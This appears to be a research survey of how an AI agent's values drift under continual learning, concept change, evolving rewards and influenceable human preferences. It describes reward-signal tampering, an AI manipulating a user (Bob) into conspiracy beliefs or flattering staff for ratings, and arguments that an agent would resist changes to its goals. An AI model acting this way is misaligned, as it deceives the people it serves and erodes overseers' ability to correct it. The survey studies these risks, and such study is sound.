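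This robot uses one number to represent both how much it wants charge and whether this dock supplies any. A robot that planned with a world model would store these separately. If it read an "out of order" sign, it could change its belief about the dock and go elsewhere at once, while wanting charge as much as before. Its behaviour would change faster than the first robot's. The more of the changeable part of the world an agent stores as beliefs, the less its values have to change when the world does.

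### Why not stop learning?

A designer who disliked these shifts could let the step size shrink as the robot gains experience. If the step size on the $n$th visit is $1/n$, the estimate is the average of all visits so far. A dock that has worked 50 times must fail 51 times before the estimate drops below half, and 451 times before it drops below a tenth. The longer the dock worked before it broke, the longer the estimate takes to fall.

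In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) compared two Q-learners in a small grid world. One kept a constant step size of 0.1, while the other let its step size fall to zero. Both made a random move 15 per cent of the time. The world had ten versions, with the same squares and moves but different walls and rewards. On every step it had a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching version, and the learners were not told when it switched. Over 250 runs, the learner with the constant step size earned more reward on average, a conclusion Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

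The experiment illustrates their definition of *continual reinforcement learning*: a problem is of this kind if "the best agents never stop learning". To make "stop" precise, they start from a set of base agents, $\Lambda_B$. For the robot, these could be all the fixed policies that it could read off some setting of its value table. A learner moves among these policies as its history grows. It has stopped learning if, after some history $h$, it behaves like a single base agent for ever. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning when none of the best agents, $\Lambda^*$, could ever do that:

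$$\text{for every }\lambda^*\in\Lambda^*:\quad \neg\,\exists h\;\exists\lambda_B\in\Lambda_B\;\forall h'\;\;\lambda^*(hh')=\lambda_B(hh')$$

Here $hh'$ is the history $h$ followed by any possible continuation $h'$.

Whether an agent counts as continually learning depends on which set of base agents is chosen. Suppose the set includes a robot that follows the fixed rule "leave a dock after two failures and try it again on Monday". That robot's favourite dock may change every week, but it never leaves its rule, so it never counts as learning. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a degenerate case, someone can always choose a different set for which the same problem is no longer continual. They argue that limits on memory and computing power usually settle the choice in practice. That seems right for engineering, but because the definition depends on this choice, "the best agents never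 stop learning" doesn't imply that their lasting values keep changing. "Best" here also means best at earning reward, so people may or may not like the result.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, reinforcement-learning researchers from the University of Alberta, have given a reason to expect most real problems to be continual. Their *big world hypothesis* is that in many decision problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. In a talk summarised by Amii (2023), an Alberta research institute, Javed concluded that such an agent cannot represent the best value function or policy. It has to use an approximation that suits the part of the world it is in now, and change that approximation when it moves to another part.

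If so, an agent's estimates should keep moving even in a world that never changes. Suppose the robot whose map leaves out the floor, and which therefore has one estimate for both docks, alternates between 20 visits to the dock in the loading bay and 20 to the one on the third floor. The best fixed estimate is still 8, which is wrong by 4 every time. A learner with a step size of 0.1 does better because its estimate keeps moving. The estimate swings between about 4.9 and 11.1 and is wrong by 3.1 on average. To an observer, the robot would seem to gain and lose a liking for docks every few weeks.

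Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, tried to formalize this mathematically. They treat the agent as a program running inside the same computation as its environment, so the world is always bigger than the agent, however large the agent grows. They give the agent an objective, *interactivity*, which it achieves by behaving in increasingly complex ways that are still predictable from its past. An agent that stops learning does badly on this objective. However, their experiments measure interactivity as the drop in prediction error compared with a copy that has stopped learning, so a stopped agent scores zero by definition. The result shows that an agent has to keep learning if its objective rewards continued learning, but it doesn't show how much a robot whose goal is to deliver parcels would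 lose by stopping.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a rival view beside the big world hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. If they are right, an agent trained in rich enough simulated worlds should manage in the real one without further learning. For an agent's values, the gap between the two views may be smaller than it looks. Even a superb general model can't contain the fact that a particular dock failed this morning, but the agent could keep that in its context window or a log and leave its weights alone. (Sutton and Javed also have a commercial stake in this. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience.)

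### Systems that already learn at work

Behdin and her co-authors apply this reasoning to products. They argue that an agent should keep learning after release if it can't reach the best policy with the resources it has and still gets a trustworthy reward signal. They exempt solved problems, since a checkers program that already plays perfectly has nothing to gain from more learning.

Behdin and colleagues illustrate the harm of stopping learning with a simulated motor that must swing a rod upright and hold it there while rust builds up in the joint. One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, they saved a copy that kept running but stopped learning. In a version without rust, the later copies did as well as the original. With rust, the copies got worse because they had never learned to push hard enough, while the original kept up. This happened across 30 runs.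 The goal was an upright rod throughout, so the original kept up by changing how it pursued the same goal.

Their commercial examples are similar. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its makers train it on whether users accept its suggestions and release an updated model about every two hours. Behdin and colleagues report that the system came to show 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, introduced an algorithm in 2021 that matches drivers to passengers and updates its value estimates from each outcome. Every match moves a driver across the city, so the algorithm keeps changing the problem it has to solve. The company credited the system with millions of extra rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

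These gains are real, though the Cursor figures don't show how much came from learning from users at all and how much came from continuing to learn without stopping. The gains were also measured in reward, and nobody in these cases was checking whether the system had come to favour something its makers hadn't intended. A matching algorithm is probably too simple for that question to be interesting.

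Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that a fixed system is safer because people can test it thoroughly before release. They answer that a fixed system either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. They want companies to monitor a learning system constantly and keep an older policy ready as a fallback. Their answer is persuasive about competence, since a robot using last year's map can hurt somebody, but less persuasive about values, because an agent can get steadily better at earning reward while losing some other disposition that the testers had checked.

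### A simulation in which only the world changes

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, came closer to testing what happens to an agent's direction. He simulated a body, something like a single-celled organism, in a virtual dish with two sources that the body can sense at short range, one of which is food. A weaker, longer-range signal marks roughly where the food should be, and a simple built-in guidance system pushes the body towards it. An evolving controller adds its own push.

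The controller gets no reward and learns nothing during its life. It has a clock that runs twenty times more slowly near food, and it expires when the clock runs out. When it expires, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over its body in the same place. A controller that spends a share $q$ of its time near food lives $1/(1-0.95q)$ times as long as it would without food. That is about 1.6 times as long for a share of 0.4 and more than five times as long for a share of 0.86. Controllers that stay near food therefore live longer and leave more copies, although nothing in them represents food as a goal.

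Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages in parallel for 100 controller lifetimes and repeated each condition three times with different random seeds. He measured the share of time the population spent near food over the last 20 lifetimes. The rule about the clock was the same in all three worlds.

In World 1, the guidance system already brought the body close to the food. Selection produced controllers that pushed backward almost constantly, rather than steering by their senses as Shkolnikov had expected. The push slowed the body so much that its heading stopped updating, and together with the guidance it left the body resting just inside the food zone. A constant push that used no senses did equally well. A controller that Shkolnikov built by hand to steer by the food signal did better than either, so selection had produced a solution that was easy to find but not the best available.

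In World 2, the long-range signal was out of date, so the trick no longer worked well. The best constant push kept the body near food 40.5 per cent of the time, and the hand-built controller did so 67.4 per cent of the time. The first generation of controllers, with only twenty adjustable numbers each, managed 3.4 per cent. By the end, the three evolved populations reached 68.4, 74.0 and 85.6 per cent. The evolved populations did much worse when Shkolnikov removed the signal that gives the food's direction, so they had come to depend on it.

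He then changed the world after 50 lifetimes. In World 3, he swapped left and right in the food signal. In a separate intervention, he left the senses alone and switched which source was food. Each time, he compared populations that kept mutating with populations he had frozen.

| Change | Population | Share of time near food, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right swapped | Frozen | Below 0.01 |
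| Left and right swapped | Still adapting | Above 0.405 in every run |
| Food moved to the other source | Frozen | 0.433, 0.173, 0.198 |
| Food moved to the other source | Still adapting | 0.802, 0.540, 0.715 |

After the swap, the frozen controllers steered away from food, using the same mapping that had once taken them to it. In the adapting populations, the typical weight on the food signal changed sign. But when Shkolnikov altered motor strength or the size of the food zone, the old controllers often still worked without adapting.

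The behaviour changed while the rule that selected it stayed the same, as the robot's drive would lead us to expect. Whether any value changed is harder to say. The swap calls for a new skill, since the population ends up near the same food by using its senses differently. Moving the food is a better candidate for a change in values, because the population had approached one object and now approaches another. But we could also say that it valued food all along. Nothing in the controller's twenty numbers would show which description is right, just as the robot's single estimate can't separate its liking for a dock from its belief that the dock works.

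*Artificial Id* is a preprint by one author, and nobody else has reproduced its results. The 2,048 lineages in a run share a world and a random stream, so Shkolnikov counts only three independent observations for each condition. Two other groups in World 3 kept mutating but couldn't evolve the size of their mutations. One failed in all three runs, while the other reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048, so continued learning doesn't guarantee adaptation. The adaptation took place across generations of controllers, not within any one controller. Shkolnikov lists nine risks of agents that persist and adapt, and claims to have demonstrated two: an unintended strategy and a change of behaviour during operation. He says the mechanism implies the erosion of a safety constraint, but he didn't test this.

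### Losing a value that nothing has contradicted

So far, something in the world has given the agent a reason to change, but continued training can also alter a preference by accident. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of performance on old material when a network trains on new material. The robot hasn't had this problem because it keeps a separate entry for every situation, so a month in one building can't affect the entry for a dock in another. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so training on one situation can change its estimates for others.

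Suppose the robot scores a dock on two features, whether it charges fast ($x_1$) and whether it is beside a lift ($x_2$), and estimates its value as

$$V=w_1x_1+w_2x_2.$$

The loading-bay dock has both features, and weights of 6 and 6 give the correct value of 12. The engineers then lend the robot to another building, where the docks beside the lifts are slow and turn out to be dead. These docks have $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, and they earn 0. Each visit multiplies $w_2$ by 0.9 and doesn't affect $w_1$. After 7 visits, $w_2$ is 2.87, so the estimate for the loading-bay dock is 8.87. After 22 visits, the estimate is 6.59, a little over half its original value, although the robot hasn't visited the loading bay in that time.

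Nothing in the new building contradicted the old value. Weights of 12 and 0 would have been right for both buildings, but the learning rule corrects only the current error. When the robot returns to the old building, a few visits to the loading bay will correct the estimate, but it may never go there if the third-floor dock now looks better. Engineers can reduce forgetting, for example by mixing old examples into the new training, but they need to know which old preferences are worth protecting.

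Besides forgetting what it has learned, a network can become less able to learn anything new, which is called *loss of plasticity*. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. They tested it on new photographs of the same two kinds, so forgetting earlier tasks couldn't lower its score. The tasks didn't get harder, but the network got worse at them. It classified up to 88 per cent of the photographs correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, one of the simplest kinds, and with some step sizes it did worse. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*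 (Dohare, 2023), reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of image, then 10, and so on up to 100. Up to about 40 kinds, its earlier learning helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After that it fell further and further behind, and by the end it was 5 per cent less accurate than the network trained from scratch. Many of its units had stopped responding to almost anything, and others had become so alike that they added little.

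The result that matters most for an agent's values came from a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which earned reward for moving forwards efficiently. Dohare and colleagues trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method also used to train language models from human feedback. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant walked well until the first change and then got worse with each one. When they kept the friction constant, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Neither the floor nor the reward had changed, so continued training was enough to destroy the ant's learned ability to walk well.

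This was a loss of ability rather than a change in what the ant wanted. But the same damage could plausibly change a preference. If the units that distinguish one floor from another stopped responding, the robot would have a single estimate for the loading-bay and third-floor docks, and its preference between them would disappear. Loss of plasticity could also preserve a value that ought to change. A robot whose network could no longer learn would keep visiting a dock that no longer worked, much like a robot whose step size had shrunk to zero, except that no engineer had chosen to stop its learning. Nobody has tested either possibility on an agent that could properly be said to have values.

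A penalty on large weights reduced the damage in many of the experiments, but some popular training methods, including dropout and the Adam optimiser, made it worse. Dohare and colleagues had the most success with *continual backpropagation*, which resets a few of the least-used units to random starting values as ordinary training continues. In the image experiment with 100 kinds, this meant replacing one unit in the last layer about every 200 updates. It removed the loss of plasticity completely there, and with a small penalty on large weights it kept the ant walking. In later work by Lewandowski and colleagues, the problem persisted in a harder setting, where agents had to keep finding new things to learn. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to do this, whereas deep linear networks did better the larger they were.

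It isn't clear how much of this applies to the largest models. In one of the simpler experiments, bigger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, but even the biggest lost some. Dohare and colleagues said in 2024 that a systematic study of large language models was impossible because a single training run would cost millions of dollars.

Continual backpropagation may also put rarely used values at risk. It ranks units by a running average of how strongly each one responds, multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. For a unit that stays silent, this average shrinks by 1 per cent at every update, so after 1,000 silent updates it is less than a twenty-thousandth of its original size. Suppose one unit in the robot's network responds only to a person lying on the floor, and makes the robot stop. In a well-run building, that unit might be silent for a year. The algorithm would then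 rank it among the least useful units in the network, and it would be among the first to be reset.

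## What happens when an agent's concepts or its sources of reward change?

Cutting the power to a charging dock changes the building, but the robot still describes the building in the same terms and responds to the same battery reading. Other changes begin with the agent. It may replace its concepts, its reward may come to depend on different things, or its behaviour may change the people whose approval earns it reward.

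### Carrying a goal over to a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. Its goal is a utility function that assigns a number to every state in the old model, but the new model has different states. The agent can't plan until the new states have numbers.

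An agent can avoid this ontological crisis if its goal is defined in terms of what it perceives, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the numbers arriving in its reward channel. The robot's drive is similar because it responds to the battery reading whichever map the robot uses. But the robot's learned estimates are attached to entries on its map, so with a new map it would keep the drive and lose its preference for a particular dock. De Blanc dislikes this solution because builders care about the world outside the agent, and a signal is only a proxy for that world. The agent may manipulate the signal, as the robot could with its maintenance menu.

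He proposes translating the goal instead. A map $\phi$ takes each state $s$ of the new model and gives the probability that it corresponds to each state $q$ of the old one. The new state's value is then the average of the old values:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_q \phi(q\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(q)$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc looks for the translation that makes the two models agree best about what will happen. He also needs a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be the tables in the old and new models that give the chance of moving between states after action $x$, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ give the chance of each sensor reading in each state. If someone translates a new state into the old model, works out the effect of $x$ there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc chooses the two maps to minimise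 the total disagreement,

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in both sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes clash. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

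De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, but it then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps between the old and new places and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs gave the correspondence below. The last column adds a different goal, that of a robot whose dock was at old place 3.

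| New place | Old place it corresponds to | Value if the goal was old place 4 | Value if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly, but the dock does so less well. New place 3 gets about half the dock's value because the translation is uncertain, not because half a dock is there. That place is two steps from either end, so it matches old place 3 counting from the left and old place 2 counting from the right, and the structure of the two models doesn't determine which match is right.

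De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It requires finite models with the same sensors and actions, and it would take too much computation for large models. His program also found several local optima, and a search that stopped at a worse one could give the agent a different goal. More fundamentally, the method matches states that play the same part in predictions, but two things can do that without mattering for the same reason.

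### When "dock" comes to mean three things

Suppose the engineers install wireless charging pads in the floor and a hatch where a machine swaps the robot's battery in a few seconds. Until now, every dock visit had three features: a cable went in, the charge rose, and the robot was parked in a bay. If the robot's value estimate is a weighted sum of these features, then any three weights that add up to 12 fit all its past visits perfectly. But different sets of weights can give different values to the pads and the hatch, which restore the robot's charge without a cable.

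| What the estimate depends on | Wired dock | Wireless pad | Battery swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cable | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the charge | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Only being parked | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| All three equally | 12 | 8 | 4 |

A robot that started with all its weights at zero would be in the last row, because the learning rule has changed the three weights by the same amount on every visit. It would prefer cables to pads and pads to swaps, though nothing in its history supports that order. As long as its drive is still training it, trying the options will correct this preference. If all three deliver the same charge and each earns 12, only the weights in the second row fit. An agent gets no such correction if it has stopped learning or if no reward signal measures its goal.

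In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue that nearly every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of features that usually occur together. When some of the features occur without the others, the concept fits less well, which they call *model splintering*. Before the twentieth century, for instance, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart surgeons, because they stop patients' hearts during some operations. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. A series of posts also called *Concept Extrapolation* mentions an extreme case, defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

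"As much of its meaning as possible" doesn't specify which parts of the meaning to keep, and each row of the robot's table keeps some of what "dock" meant. Doctors had an advantage over the robot because they knew what they used the concept of death for and could ask which feature mattered for those uses. Franklin and colleagues also consider continual learning essential here. They think that if an agent stops learning, its values will gradually stop matching what it was supposed to value, even if nothing inside it changes.

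*CoinRun* describes an attempt to automate the process with the game-playing agent that ran past coins to the end of the level. The new agent recorded its first 50 time steps in each of 50 levels with the coin in a random place, without receiving any reward. A program called ACE compared these records with the training data and produced two reward functions that fitted the training data equally well, one for touching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then looked at two pictures and chose the coin. After training for 100,000 steps on its own estimate of that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of new levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the original agent. A version that pursued the average of the two rewards, without a person choosing between them, got it in 65.42 per cent.

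The robot could do the same, and averaging the first three rows of its table happens to give the fourth. But the evidence is limited. ACE is a proprietary algorithm of Aligned AI, the company behind the study, and the study covers one game. The original agent had no practice on the new levels, so practice may account for part of the gain, though there was very little of it compared with the original training. The better result also depended on a person who already knew what the game was for and could supply the value once ACE had found the question.

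In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes thinks people underestimate how often an AI would need that person. People judge whether a strange new situation counts as "human flourishing" by consulting their own sense of right and wrong from several angles, so the concept seems to extend to new cases almost automatically. A machine that had learned the concept but lacked human social instincts would have only the concept's associations to go on. Byrnes suggests it might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also build new concepts that start with no value attached, and end up indifferent to what it used to care about. The robot risks this indifference if every entry in its new map of power fields has an estimate of zero.

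A reader replied that current language models already reason well about unusual moral cases, using intuitions they picked up from human writing and later training. Byrnes had anticipated this reply, arguing that most strange scenarios are not new to such a model because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He thinks truly new circumstances will come, just as today's world would be new to an ancient Egyptian. Neither offers a test, and one would be hard to design because any scenario a tester can write down probably resembles something in the training data.

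### Does new understanding bring new values?

In 2022 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked whether a mind that gains a great deal of understanding must also change what it values. An agent's values concern the possible worlds it can conceive of, and new concepts change which worlds those are. The old values may have several translations into the new concepts, with no basis for choosing one over another. New understanding also influences the agent directly. If the robot's new field map recommends a route and the older parts of its software can't check the reasoning, following the route gives the new part some control over the robot.

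Benson-Tilsen puts this as a dilemma. If the agent fully absorbs the new understanding, its values have shifted. If it keeps the understanding separate, then whatever does the understanding has its own agency and may conflict with the agent. His conclusion depends partly on using "values" very broadly, for any way in which parts of a mind control each other or the world. If values are instead lasting dispositions to favour some outcomes, a robot could learn a great deal about power fields and still favour a charged battery. He also mentions a way out, which is for the agent to act on new understanding only when the predicted consequences have a clear meaning in its old concepts. The robot would then use the field map to find power but leave the battery hatch alone until someone tells it whether swapping the battery counts as charging.

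Other researchers hope that the important concepts will survive. John Wentworth, Jeremy Gillen and others study *natural abstractions*, concepts that many different learners would arrive at because they summarise the world well. Temperature is an encouraging example, because quantum physics replaced the account of atoms behind it, yet a thermostat bought before the change would still keep the room comfortable afterwards. Similarly, any map that helps the robot plan its day has to contain something that predicts its battery reading, so the concept "charge" is much more likely to survive than "dock".

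Byrnes says this research isn't obviously doomed, but he doesn't know of any concept that would work for a powerful AI. The concept would have to stay precise in every future the AI could bring about, be safe to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful enough to help society resist other dangerous AIs. He adds that new technology can change which abstractions fit the world. An agent deciding whether to build something has to evaluate a world that contains it, and today's concepts may describe that world badly. The concept of temperature remained useful when people found a better theory of the same room, but a new technology could change many of the things people care about, such as privacy or friendship, as well as how people describe them.

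### When the rewards themselves evolve

So far, the robot's drive has kept the same set point and formula, and the rewards that Singh and colleagues found by search stayed fixed throughout each agent's life. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, let the rewards change as the simulation ran. He populated a small virtual world with creatures called Ents, which eat plants, mate and live for up to about 200 seconds. Their reward is a sum of seven parts, each multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficients start at 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring and −1 for pain. Picking up a coin also starts at 0.3, although coins don't benefit an Ent and take time and energy to collect. All the Ents share one neural network, which chooses their actions and can keep learning.

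Bailey calls his algorithm RULE, for Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation:

1. Each Ent inherits its mother's coefficients, along with her expectations of how much reward of each kind an Ent should have collected by a given age.
2. It adds up the reward it gets from each kind.
3. When it gives birth, the program compares the totals with the expectations. If the Ent has had more reward from coins than expected, its offspring inherits a slightly higher coefficient for coins and a higher expectation. If it has had less, both go down.

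For a mother of age $\tau$ who has collected $A_i$ from the $i$th kind of reward and expected $E_i(\tau)$, the offspring's coefficient is

$$\theta_i+\beta_i\,\operatorname{sign}\big(A_i-E_i(\tau)\big),$$

where $\beta_i$ is a fixed step. Only the coefficient for pain never changes.

Under the rule, a mother who picks up an unusually large number of coins passes on a stronger reward for coins, however bad that is for her offspring. According to Bailey, the coefficient can still fall because heavy collectors have less time to eat and mate, so they leave fewer descendants, and most births then lower the coefficient.

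He tested this by steadily increasing the number of coins that fell into the world. A population with fixed behaviour always survived when up to 30 coins fell every ten seconds and always died out at 50 or more. In the test, the rate rose from 10 coins every ten seconds to either 107 or 150 over 10,000 seconds.

| What could change | Populations that survived the slower rise | Populations that survived the faster rise |
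|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, through learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Learning under fixed rewards delayed the collapse from about 6,200 to about 10,000 seconds in the slower test, but the Ents were still learning to earn rewards for collecting coins. With RULE, the coin coefficient fell from 0.3 to about 0.03. The surviving Ents still picked up nearby coins but would no longer leave food or a mate to get one. Letting genes vary as well was fatal when the coins increased quickly. Bailey suspects that bad combinations of genes shrank the population before the rewards could adjust.

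When he made the coins beneficial, each one supplied energy and made reproduction more likely. Their coefficient rose to the maximum of 1 in all 12 runs, and the coefficient for ordinary food dropped well below its starting value. When he made the coins mildly poisonous and increased them slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived and almost stopped collecting them. A stronger poison that increased quickly killed all 12 populations, but because both the strength and the rate of increase changed, we can't tell which mattered more. Populations that had never encountered coins and started with a coin coefficient of 0.001 ignored useless coins but learned to seek beneficial ones.

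This is the clearest demonstration so far that an agent's standard of success can change without anyone editing it, but no Ent revised its own rewards during its life. The revisions happened at birth, and much of the change came from selection. Bailey suggests that agents without offspring could periodically replace themselves with an updated copy, but he didn't test this. The results also don't prove that fixed rewards must fail. An Ent receives a penalty of 1 for dying early, so leaving coins alone would eventually have been worthwhile under the original rewards. Bailey thinks the Ents might have discovered this if they could have started again many times, but they had only one history, and it ended before they discovered it. Bailey also chose the seven rewards in advance, so RULE could change their weights but not add new ones.

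Whether this result is desirable depends on what the coins stand for. Bailey meant them to be frivolous, but delivering parcels is just as frivolous for the robot, since it drains the battery without helping it survive. Suppose engineers ran a fleet under RULE and copied whichever robots stayed charged. As the number of parcels rose, the fleet might learn to stop delivering them, which would be a success by Bailey's standard. The engineers might also struggle to work out the reason from the coefficients. Bailey points out that a high reward for eating could persist because it starves out a competing species, and nobody could infer that purpose from the reward.

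Agents might also exploit an arrangement like this by behaving in ways that inflate their own coefficients. Bailey looked for this in stable conditions, where most of the coefficients had room to rise, and found no systematic increase. He thinks the demands of survival may have left the agents little opportunity to do so. A harder test would use agents with plenty of charge and spare time.

### Rewards that come from people

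An agent can also change its reward by changing the people who provide it. Suppose the engineers add staff ratings to the robot's reward. The robot can raise its ratings by delivering faster, but flattering the receptionist or lowering everyone's expectations may be easier. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what an agent should aim for when people's preferences can change and the agent can influence them.

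They start from the usual formal setting for reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. They add a set of cognitive states $\theta$, which cover a person's preferences, beliefs and moods, and give each its own reward function $R_\theta$. An action now changes the person as well as the world:

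$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The agent's designers then have to decide which version of the person judges each step.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them and rates the first showing −100, but it turns him into a believer, who then rates each further showing +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to how he was. Ten showings in a row therefore score 800 by his ratings at the time, −1,000 by his original preferences and 1,000 by a believer's. If doing nothing scores zero, an AI that maximises his ratings at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average in the long run, by any fixed margin, such an AI will bring about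 the change, provided it plans far enough ahead for the continuing gains to outweigh the one-time loss.

The same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons and grows into an adult who is glad of them. Many people would side with the adult, even if they see the original Bob as the real one. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we sometimes can't tell from the formal structure alone which influence is acceptable. They also compare eight objectives.

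| Objective | Who judges | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards converting him even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | If he starts as a believer, keeps him one |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Can't help them develop better than that, and can still push them off that course |
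| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | Weakens the AI and still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | Relies on the designer's choice, and can still push the person away from that version |
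| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Allows only inaction in Bob's case |

Serving a person's preference can lead them to lose it. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves the initial Derek encourages him to become one. Living as a poet makes him hate it, and he rates each further step −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it goes only by the initial Derek's judgement.

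Shortening an agent's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. It rules out slow forms of influence, but clickbait earns reward immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a short-sighted system chooses it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this problem.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every reachable version of the person would like it at least as much as having the AI do nothing:

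$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta$$

Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. This protects everyone the person might become, but it also lets one extreme version veto almost any policy. For example, a therapy chatbot would have to satisfy even the version of the patient who is determined not to get better.

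These examples are deliberately tiny, and they assume that people's preferences and how they change are fully known. They show that each objective fails in some case. They don't show how often real systems influence people, or that a ninth objective couldn't do better. Carroll and colleagues note that their analysis predicts the kind of influence seen in clickbait and chatbot flattery. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences are changing without having solved the theoretical problem.

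### Which of these changes the agent's values?

Comparing the agent with a copy saved before the change can also help here, provided that both are tested in situations the copy can describe. If they make the same choices in those situations and differ only in ones the copy's concepts don't cover, the agent is applying an old value to new situations.

By this test, Bailey's populations changed their values. Early and late Ents facing the same coin and the same plant would tend to choose differently, and no new fact about coins would explain the difference. The early Ents went on collecting coins while their populations died out, which counts against the view that Ents valued survival throughout. In the case of influence on people, the person's values certainly change, but an AI that maximises ratings may be pursuing the same objective before and after. If the AI is also learning, its own values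 can change as a result. A robot that once favoured fast deliveries because they pleased the staff may come to favour flattery, and it will then choose flattery even with people whose values it hasn't yet changed.

Whether new concepts change an agent's values is disputed. The robot that still likes its wired dock and has to decide about wireless pads seems only to be extending a value it already had. But the old concept of death already covered a patient with a stopped heart, and the new concept gives a different answer about whether that patient is dead. Franklin and colleagues would say that the value stayed the same and the description improved. Benson-Tilsen's argument suggests that whoever revised the concept made a choice the old values didn't settle. People can't easily resolve this from their own history, because they tend to decide afterwards that whatever they kept was what they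 had truly valued.

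## Would an agent protect its values from further learning?

Bailey's Ents and the robot at the broken dock couldn't foresee that learning would change what they favoured, so they couldn't try to prevent it. A more capable agent might foresee the change and resist it.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) makes the best-known argument that an agent would protect its values. A capable agent compares the futures its actions could lead to and picks the one that best serves its present goals. If its goals changed, it would start working toward something else, which would usually serve its present goals less well, so it avoids the change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them, after which it would work against everything it used to want.

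Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a similar example in *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry on the website Arbital. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and somebody offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would kill people if he took it. His dislike of murder is enough reason to refuse, even if he isn't attached to his values for their own sake.

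### Three ways to judge a change

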